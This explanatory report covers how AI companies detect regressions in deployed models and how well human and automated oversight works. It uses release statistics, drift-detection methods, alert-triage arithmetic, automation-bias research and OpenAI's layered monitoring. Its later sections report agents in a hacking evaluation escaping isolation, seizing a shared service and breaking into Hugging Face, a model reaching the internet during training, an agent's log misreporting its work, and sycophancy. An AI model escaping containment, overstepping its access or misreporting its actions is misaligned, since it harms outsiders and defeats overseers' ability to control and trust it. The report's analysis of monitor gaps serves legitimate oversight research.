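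Averaging over different kinds of behaviour dilutes a change in the same way. If a model gets 7 points worse on one of seven equally weighted traits, its overall score falls by only 1 point. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports an example from work that altered two small open-weight models by training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits did not change, although self-interest and acceptance of human oversight had both clearly shifted.

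A fault that affects a small share of traffic can also spread without anyone deciding to expand it. For 24 days, Anthropic's misrouting was in effect an unmonitored 0.8 percent canary. The load-balancing change then increased that share as much as twentyfold. With steady traffic, misrouting at the peak rate would have affected as many requests in a little over a day as in the previous 24 days combined. A release schedule limits exposure only if no other change can alter the share of traffic that reaches the fault. Engineers could have set an alarm on the number of short requests arriving at long-text servers, which they can count without evaluating any answers.

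### Masking and interactions

Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug in Claude Code harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, involved message queuing. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning. This change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build.

An improvement can hide a regression if the two are released together. Anthropic released the prompt line limiting answer length alongside Opus 4.7. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model raised a score by 5 points and the prompt line lowered it by 3. A comparison with the old model and old prompt would show a 2-point gain.

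Changes can also affect each other. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when a change is on and 0 when it is off. The effect on quality is then

ΔQ = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₁·x₂

Testing two changes separately measures the effect of each but misses any effect that appears only when both are on. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Anthropic's length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The load-balancing change of August 2025 misrouted requests only because a routing error already existed, so it would have passed a test on correctly configured servers.

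With k changes that can each be on or off, there are 2^k combinations. Ten changes give 1,024, and 60 give more than a quintillion. Sixty is realistic, because the Codex team removed over 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) and was removing 80 more. Engineers can't test every combination of 60 flags, but they can test every pair. Ten well-chosen configurations are enough to include all four on-off settings of each pair. This finds crashes with few tests. Slight losses of quality are harder to find, because detecting an interaction takes about four times as many requests as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

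Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on increasing shares of harmful advice. With reasoning on, a version trained on 75 percent harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice, and the change became visible only at 90 percent. With reasoning off, the same models got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company could therefore pass new weights through a canary with reasoning on, then expose the problem months later by turning reasoning off to save money. Only shortening the reasoning might not expose it, since a few hundred tokens were enough to hide most of the shift. Kaplan produced the drift deliberately in a small model, so nobody yet knows how often ordinary updates to large models have this effect.

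### Gradual decline

Suppose a company accepts any new version that is at most 1 percent worse than the current one, and ten successive changes each cost 0.5 percent. All ten pass. The quality that remains is

0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951

so the service has lost about 4.9 percent. After 50 such changes it would have lost 22 percent. Each comparison was correct, but the standard fell with every release. If the company had compared each version with the original instead, using the same 1 percent limit, it would have stopped the third change, which brings the total loss to 1.5 percent.

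Statisticians who study drug trials call this kind of decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines it for a US Food and Drug Administration proposal to let makers of medical AI update their products without a new review each time. The paper uses simulations to compare several automatic approval rules. One rule tests each update against the current version and allows it to be slightly worse, so the standard can fall over time, as in the example above. Another tests each update against the first approved version. This sets a floor, but if the product has improved by 10 points since then, a later update can lose nearly all of that gain and still pass.

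Gradual decline was common under these simple rules. Feng and colleagues reduced it with rules that compare each candidate with several previously approved versions and limit errors across the whole series of decisions, not just in each test. These rules still approved most of the useful updates that the simple ones did. However, the simulations assumed that patients and data stay the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, a 2020 paper, warns that such guarantees fail when patients and data change. They may therefore not hold for a chatbot, whose users and their questions change constantly.

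### What the remedies cost

Engineers keep an old version as a fixed reference and regularly compare the current version with it, as well as with its immediate predecessor. In the example of ten changes, the total loss is nearly ten times as large as the loss from each step, so detecting it takes about a hundredth as many requests as detecting a single step. The company should replace the reference when quality improves, because a model that later declines could still be better than the old reference. It also has to preserve the old server setup and prompt along with the weights, since a fault in the new servers or prompt would otherwise affect both sides of the comparison.

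A **long-term holdback group** is a small random group of users who stay on the old version for months. Comparing them with other users shows the total effect of all the changes on real people. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the experience of experts from 15 online platforms, describes a Facebook experiment that shows why the length of a comparison can matter. Facebook removed some quality signals, including one against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

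Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. But Sigerson and colleagues focused mainly on single changes and business outcomes, and do not cover how to measure the combined effect of many changes. Holdbacks can also be wasteful. *SQR* (2018), a paper on online experiments, observes that companies often leave them running for a long time, then end them without learning anything, and recommends them only to answer a clear question. For an AI company, a holdback means keeping an old model on expensive chips and denying some users improvements. It would be wrong to withhold important safety fixes from those users, but once they receive the fixes, they are no longer using quite the old version.

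Releasing one change at a time makes causes easy to identify, but ten changes with a two-day soak each take 20 days. Engineers can save time by switching each change on or off at random for each user, independently of the others, so that the same traffic tests all ten. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), which describes experiments at Microsoft, notes that testing several features together requires more complicated designs. Testing changes together also gives users combinations that nobody has tried.

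Anthropic found the harmful prompt line by removing lines from the full prompt one at a time. For a 20-line prompt, this takes 21 runs, including one with the full prompt, while testing every combination of lines would take more than a million. Because the other lines stay in place, the method can find a line that does harm only in combination with them. But if either of two lines is enough to make the model careless, removing one changes nothing, so the method misses both.

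In continuous evaluation, engineers send test questions through the live production service all day, including its routers and caches. This could have exposed the load-balancing fault, but only about 0.8 percent of the test questions would have reached the wrong servers, so engineers also need to test each group of servers directly. The Codex team found the weaker machines by testing each type of hardware this way.

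*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as change-point detection, where engineers try to notice a lasting shift soon after it begins. A standard method keeps a running total of bad results. Each day, engineers calculate z, the number of standard deviations by which the score is below its usual average, and update the total:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

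They raise an alarm when C reaches a threshold. If daily scores are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about once in 930 days, and a fall of one standard deviation takes about 10 days to detect. A threshold of 4 shortens the delay to 8 days but gives a false alarm about once in 340 days. With a threshold of 5, a fall of two standard deviations takes about 4 days to detect, which is as long as Anthropic's length limit was in effect.

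Engineers also need to know how small a fault their evaluation can detect. Google Cloud's trial with a deliberately broken version can't show this, so Kaplan makes models worse by known amounts and checks which changes the evaluation detects. When it detects no change, the team can then say how large a change the evaluation might have missed. If Anthropic had known that its evaluations could not detect a 3 percent loss, several weeks without a regression would have reassured it less.

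Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. A useful record would give the time of each change and the models, platforms and share of traffic it reached, and each complaint would include the same details. OpenAI built something close to this for Codex, with a feedback command that let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. Detailed records reduce privacy because they contain more information about users, and they also take more work. Both companies ask users to submit conversations themselves, which gives engineers the evidence with the user's agreement but misses people who don't realise that anything is wrong.

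### How outsiders detect unannounced changes

Customers need their own checks if a provider changes a model without telling them. In the best-known early attempt, in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, partly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The two versions were openly different, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out, so *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) is mistaken in describing the fall as happening "without any version change".

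Repeating a set of tests every day can reveal silent changes, but it is expensive and not very sensitive. One project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. MarginLab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, one day's results can confirm only a change of about 13.8 percent or more. The threshold falls to 4.8 percent with a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 percent with four weeks' 1,400 tasks. The 3 percent drop from Anthropic's length limit lasted four days, which was too short for these tests to confirm it.

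Newer methods don't measure quality at all, which makes them far cheaper. Log-probability tracking, the method behind the study of 189 endpoints described earlier, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them over samples from two periods and calculate the mean difference across tokens:

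S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

Here ā_i and b̄_i are the averages for token i in the two periods. The researchers then shuffle the samples between the periods many times. If very few shuffles produce a difference as large as S, the service has probably changed. In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Checking GPT-4.1 every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a test that uses algebra questions. But only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, return these probabilities.

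*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a test that needs only the model's ordinary output. At a temperature of zero, a model almost always gives the same first token in response to the same prompt. For a few prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are tied for most likely, and the model may return either. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns only one of them. The test sends five such prompts three times each. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers to one prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

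The researchers found border inputs for 78 percent of 131 endpoints. In an earlier trial they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

Other tests check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. *KBF* (2026) tests models on facts at the edge of their knowledge, where different models tend to fail on different questions. Of 28 reseller endpoints, 7 gave answers that did not match the advertised model, and most of the mismatches involved expensive Claude models. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates this problem from drift, where a model keeps its name but may no longer have the configuration the customer tested.

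Outsiders also have trouble detecting a change that affects only a small share of responses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) measures how the chance of detecting a substitute model depends on the share of answers it supplies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could hide a substitution by randomly mixing answers from the real model and a cheaper one. Accidental changes can be hard to detect for the same reason. At Anthropic's initial misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, a check of 15 requests would have had only an 11 percent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once.

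Outsiders can occasionally find the cause as well as the change. On 1 October 2025, OpenAI released a version of Codex with a security change that altered the settings passed to other programs. The change slowed some users' work without producing an error message, but only in the public build and on certain machines. The Codex team's investigation ended that month without finding the cause. Fitch recounts in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that he reported it on 8 January 2026, with instructions for reproducing the fault, and a fix followed the next day. He could trace the fault because the source code of the Codex command-line program is public, whereas customers cannot inspect the routers and servers behind a model.

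## What people watching dashboards can and cannot catch

Measurements and statistical tests can stop a rollout only if someone acts on them or has set up software to do so. Many companies also rely on people to judge quality. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long agent tasks, cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74 percent depended mainly on human evaluation.

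### From a wrong answer to a decision

Suppose a new version of a chatbot occasionally misreads a decimal point and tells someone to take 5 milligrams of a medicine instead of 0.5. The company will withdraw the version because of this fault only if information about it survives seven steps:

| Step | What happens | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The service stores the conversation | Text that the company has promised not to keep |
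| Aggregation | Software turns many conversations into a few figures | One dangerous answer among thousands of good ones |
| Threshold | Software compares each figure with a limit | Any rise that stays below the limit |
| Alert | Software notifies someone | Messages that arrive when nobody is on duty |
| Reading | That person looks at the evidence | Context missing from the alert |
| Judgment | The person decides what the evidence means | New faults that look like familiar, harmless ones |
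| Authority | Someone orders a rollback | Time, if the person who understands the fault can't give the order |

A dashboard shows only what someone chose to measure, usually averaged over many conversations. Unless the company counts dosage errors, an answer that gives the wrong dose will look like any other quick reply of normal length. Complaints may not help much either, because a fault that affects few conversations barely raises the overall complaint rate and can stay below the alert threshold.

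Logs can also be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used a web-browsing agent to add side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. Engineers who judge an agent by its own log can make the same mistake, so they need a separate record of what happened.

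Investigating an alert may not lead anyone to stop the activity behind it. Staff had investigated some of the warning signs before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a security tool flagged unusual network activity in the research environment on 27 June. Responders correctly traced it to agents in a test of hacking ability, which were using a shared software service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

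The service failed on 4 July. After another alert, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and tightened its restrictions, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and had broken into Hugging Face by 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July.

This happened during internal tests, but engineers responsible for a customer rollout also have to interpret alerts under time pressure. The people who investigated the 27 June alert correctly identified its source, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant the agents' messages were. This mistake is understandable, because suspicious network activity in a hacking test can easily look like a model following its instructions. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could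 have led to a faster response.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring from intervention. Monitoring requires knowing what the system is doing, and intervention requires the opportunity and resources to stop it. Different people may have the knowledge and the means to act. An engineer on night duty may understand a fault but hesitate to stop an expensive training run, while a manager who could stop it knows about the fault only from the engineer's message.

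OpenAI has since changed the default for its most serious alerts. Under a rule in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the teams on call should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the June alert had the highest priority, responders would have needed a reason to continue the test under this rule, instead of a reason to stop it. A non-inferiority test shifts the burden of proof in the same way and has a similar drawback, because some harmless work will stop when staff can't settle the question in time.

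### How many alerts people can review

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 is seriously bad. A monitor flags 90 percent of the bad conversations (its recall) and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 90 of the 100 bad conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 112 alerts is real. At two minutes each, people would need about 336 hours a day to read all of the roughly 10,090 alerts. If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the company needs about 56 reviewers.

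In general, for N conversations with a bad share b, a monitor with recall R and a false-alarm rate f produces

A = N · [b·R + (1 − b)·f]

alerts. When b is small, almost all the work comes from the second term:

| Change to the example | Alerts per day | Real cases among them | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,089 | 90 | 336 |
| Recall rises from 90% to 99% | 10,098 | 99 | 337 |
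| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 36 |
| Bad conversations become ten times as common | 10,890 | 900 | 363 |
| Monitor covers only a 1% canary | 101 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

Two people could easily review the canary's alerts, but they would see about one real case a day. As with the safety classifiers described earlier, false alarms would hide even a doubling of the bad conversations, so reviewers would have to count confirmed cases for weeks.

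A company without 56 reviewers has to skip some alerts or spend less time on each. Five people with 30 hours between them could read 900 alerts properly, but they would see only about 8 of the day's 100 bad conversations. If they looked at every alert instead, they would have 11 seconds for each, which is too short to read most conversations.

Another option is to have a second, more careful model check what the first has flagged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measured error rates for such a pair, which decides whether Claude Code may carry out an action. The quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of a set of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With the second check added, false alarms fell to 0.4 percent but misses rose to 17 percent. Applied to the chatbot above, these rates would cut the reading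 from about 2,800 hours a day to 136, but reviewers would no longer see 10 of the bad conversations that the first check had caught. The 17 percent comes from only 52 real actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

The low share of real cases also affects how a sensible reviewer should read each alert. In signal detection theory, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* applies to monitoring, the observer weighs the evidence against the odds and the costs. The reviewer should treat an alert as real if

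P(evidence | bad) / P(evidence | harmless) > (9,999 / 90) · (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, flagging a conversation is justified only if the evidence is at least 111 times as likely in a bad conversation as in a harmless one. If a miss is ten times as harmful, 11 times is enough. A reviewer who dismisses nearly everything may therefore be responding reasonably to how rare bad conversations are. Telling that reviewer to be more careful won't help, but reducing false alarms and making clear how harmful a miss would be will.

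### Vigilance, automation bias and alarm fatigue

In practice people do worse than this ideal reviewer, partly because their attention declines. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. In his best-known experiment, people spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step a second round a blank clock face, and reported the rare double steps. They missed about one in six in the first half hour and more than one in four after that. Later research confirmed the pattern, which *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises as a decline in detection that gets worse as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer.

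Few release engineers stare at one dial for two hours, because software monitors the metrics and alerts them. Mackworth's result applies more directly to someone who reads sampled conversations all afternoon or watches graphs through a long soak period in which nothing happens. Shorter shifts help in these cases.

Automation bias is harder to correct. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on people supervising automated systems, many of them in simulated cockpits. People checked less when the automation was usually right, especially if they had other work to do. They missed problems the system did not report, and they followed wrong advice even when correct information was available. Both experts and novices made these errors, whether alone or in teams, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented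 them.

This evidence fits release work rather well, because most canaries pass, the tool that judges them is usually right, and the engineer on duty is also writing code or answering messages. The engineer is likely to check a green result less carefully on the hundredth release than on the first. But unlike a pilot, who may have seconds to react, an engineer can delay a release until the next morning, so pressure to decide quickly is often the company's choice.

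Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less, or more slowly, to alarms after many false ones. Hospitals have studied it most. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in a month. Of the 12,671 irregular-heart-rhythm alarms the researchers checked, 89 percent were false, compared with 99 percent of alerts in the chatbot example. The study counted alarms, so it is better evidence of the burden on nurses than of how many emergencies they missed. Unlike nurses, release engineers can often rewrite a bad alarm themselves.

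*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review. Reviewers trust the system too much, then approve requests by reflex, and eventually lose the skills needed to notice an error. This can continue for a long time before a serious fault occurs, while the records show that a person approved everything.

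### Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check work that appears finished. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, an error made the automatic checks fail. In the last two, the code passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as ignoring a requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

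Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of cases. Many had run generic checks that could not have exposed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Success rose from 17 percent among beginners to 57 percent among advanced programmers, but those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

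A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects on the task right after the failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, a team may check carefully right after an incident but much less carefully after its next clean release.

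Before starting their last three solutions, participants also saw how their first three had performed. Their success with silent defects rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, though practice may explain part of this. Release engineers often get no such feedback. They soon learn about a crash they let through, but may never hear about a slight loss of quality.

Better displays may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 participants, on how people check a web-browsing agent's work. In the first, people worked with the agent on tasks such as comparing the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. The final answer to the aquarium task was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The records of the agent's steps were so long and repetitive that people skimmed them and missed small errors.

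The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, it suggests that companies may not learn whether a new dashboard helps engineers catch errors by asking them whether they like it.

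People who accepted wrong answers in these studies often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. This complicates the advice in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which argues that reviewing finished work can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people must supervise while the agent is working. Supervisors do need to see more than the result, but a plausible account of each step can persuade them to stop checking. A reviewer could reduce this risk by checking the result against the original request before reading the agent's explanation.

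None of these volunteers were deciding whether to release a model to millions of users. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on overseeing AI uses artificial checking tasks or makes conceptual arguments, and little of it examines how people do the work. Release engineers know their systems far better than a volunteer knows an unfamiliar Python task, and they can ask colleagues. But they usually have only an average to look at during a rollout, while the volunteers had the faulty code in front of them.

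### Approving an agent's actions

The largest dataset on people approving an AI system's actions comes from Claude Code, which in its manual mode asks for permission before running many commands. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 percent of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

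A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. To find out how people respond to unsafe ones, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about permissions. They rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

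The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like alarm fatigue, although people who reached their fiftieth request may also have been faster and less careful from the start.

The testers would have added little to the classifier. They rejected only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone.

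Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify a new default. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no project of their own to lose. The classifier also does worse on harder cases. In the earlier test, it missed 17 percent of real actions, mostly ones where the user had said something that resembled permission. In that earlier post, Anthropic wrote that the classifier was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The later results don't contradict this, because they compare the classifier with hurried review.

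Release engineers are most like Claude Code users when their company requires them to approve every step of every rollout manually. An engineer who approves 50 routine steps a week is likely to approve a bad one too. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39 percent of the time. Plans come up less often than commands, and users know whether a plan matches what they wanted. A company might therefore get better judgments from one proper review before a release goes to all users than from a dozen approvals along the way.

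### What the law asks, and Green's objection

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and marking exams. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

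These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Even then, they won't cover every staged rollout. A general chatbot isn't a high-risk system merely because many people use it, although a recruitment tool built on the same model may be one.

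In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues against relying on them. He finds that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. The requirement also makes flawed systems seem acceptable, because an agency can say that a person makes the final decision. The agency can then blame that person when something goes wrong, even though it chose the system.

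The evidence on automation bias supports his first point. If experts keep making these errors after training and instructions, Article 14's awareness requirement is a weak safeguard. His second point also applies to companies. A company could truthfully say that an engineer approves every release, even if the engineer has only 11 seconds to look at each alert.

Green would instead put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review its case. Defenders of human oversight can answer that Article 14 already demands "effective" oversight, which a well-run regulator could interpret as requiring such evidence, and that removing the human reviewer wouldn't improve a flawed system. Both answers are fair, but they depend on someone measuring whether the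 reviewers catch anything.

A company can measure how often reviewers catch faults by planting known ones among the alerts, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. Airports similarly add images of weapons to the X-rays that screeners see. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted faults, the reviewer's true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 percent. Planting faults also makes realistic faults less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. But the planted faults must resemble the ones that matter, or the company will only learn how well its reviewers find easy ones.

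The AI Act requires two people to verify certain identifications made by remote biometric systems. A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because both reviewers tend to miss the same hard defects. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people resolved 8 percent of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75 percent in the easiest. If these two kinds of defect were equally common, one reviewer would find about 42 percent of them. Two reviewers would find about 55 percent, compared with 66 percent if their errors were independent. A second reviewer who looks for different kinds of fault would probably add more.

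### Where human judgment is better than a metric

People are most useful for catching faults that nobody has categorized yet. A metric measures what its designer had in mind, but a person reading a conversation can notice something odd before knowing what to call it. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something odd about the GPT-4o update in April 2025, but the company overruled them. To catch such faults, a company has to give people time to read conversations that no monitor has flagged, and take their judgments seriously.

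People can also investigate when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a new version gets more thumbs-up votes, but a hospital complains that the version's answers have become vague. A formula combining the two signals will give most weight to the votes because there are more of them. But an engineer can call the hospital, read the answers and discover that the new version omits doses, which could justify a rollback even if no average metric has worsened.

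Some decisions depend on values, so more data will not settle them. OpenAI faced one when it replayed past conversations and predicted from them that GPT-5.6 Sol would do worse on sexual content but better on mental health. People can use statistics to measure each change, but not to decide how much one harm matters compared with another. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users also changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer while the agent was carrying out the task. This is one reason the researchers expect human review to remain necessary even as models improve.

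A release form should ask what the engineer checked and what result would have stopped the release, rather than whether the engineer is confident. In the Python experiment, confidence barely differed between people who had resolved the silent defect and people who had missed it. Their own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the one they resolved.

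### Automated triage with a person at the end

Since people can't read ten thousand alerts a day, companies use models to sort the alerts and pass on only the most serious. OpenAI described its system in a post on 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit, it has four layers, each slower and more expensive than the last:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little.
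2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, another investigation compares the agent's record with separate evidence, such as network logs, before deciding whether to call a person.

OpenAI sends activity from its most advanced training runs and its employees' use of Codex straight to the reviewing model, skipping the first layer. Elsewhere, the reviewing model gets whatever the first layer flags, plus a random 5 percent of the rest. This random sample can reveal a kind of incident that the first layer misses repeatedly, but it is little protection against a single disaster, because it has only a 5 percent chance of including any one missed incident. If the first layer misses 60 incidents of the same kind, the sample has about a 95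 percent chance of including at least one.

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitored.

OpenAI's best evidence that the system works comes from a September training run in which a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. By OpenAI's account, monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the isolation. Business Today reports the same figures, but it took them from OpenAI, so its report isn't independent confirmation. Eighteen minutes is fast for a human response, but an agent that acts every five seconds would take 216 actions in that time.

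OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI knew what had happened when it ran this test, and Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, notes that nobody has published an independent check. The replay also can't show what the person receiving the alert would have done, and the responders on 27 June had an alert too.

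According to the post, the July attack began during internal cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour. In March 2026, AINews had reported that OpenAI's monitoring system escalated about 1,000 conversations for human review, out of tens of millions, and that none reached the highest level of severity. The system had also flagged every case that employees reported on their own. These results were reassuring, but they came mainly from monitoring OpenAI staff's use of coding agents and were no evidence about the evaluations where the attack later began.

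Comparing the monitor's results with employees' reports is a useful check because the reports are a separate source. But it can reveal only misses that a person noticed, and some incidents may escape both the monitor and employees. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic, according to IT Brief UK. Diario TI reports that the October post gives no detection rates either.

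Triage also changes the human decision, because by the time someone receives an alert, several models have classified it as serious and generated an account of what happened. The responder has minutes to agree or disagree, and the experiments on agent oversight suggest that a coherent account is persuasive even when it is wrong. The account should therefore include the raw evidence and at least one innocent explanation, so that the responder can correct a false alarm. Responders never see the cases that an earlier layer dismissed, so the company also needs people to read a sample of those.

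For some critical alerts, OpenAI's system pauses the work automatically and people investigate afterwards. This is a better use of slow human judgment, because a wrong pause usually wastes some computing time, while a missed breach can harm outsiders. False alarms still limit how widely OpenAI can use the system. Only alerts from frontier training can trigger a call to staff at any hour. Most other alerts wait for working hours, and the company has switched off calls for employees' use of Codex. At the time of the post, OpenAI was still building a safeguard to pause work when nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

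OpenAI runs a version of the system on some customers' use of its most capable models, but does not routinely send those cases to its own reviewers. Where the system can intervene, it pauses the conversation and shows the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their security teams. The customer then makes the final decision, and may be as used to clicking "approve" as the testers in Anthropic's study.
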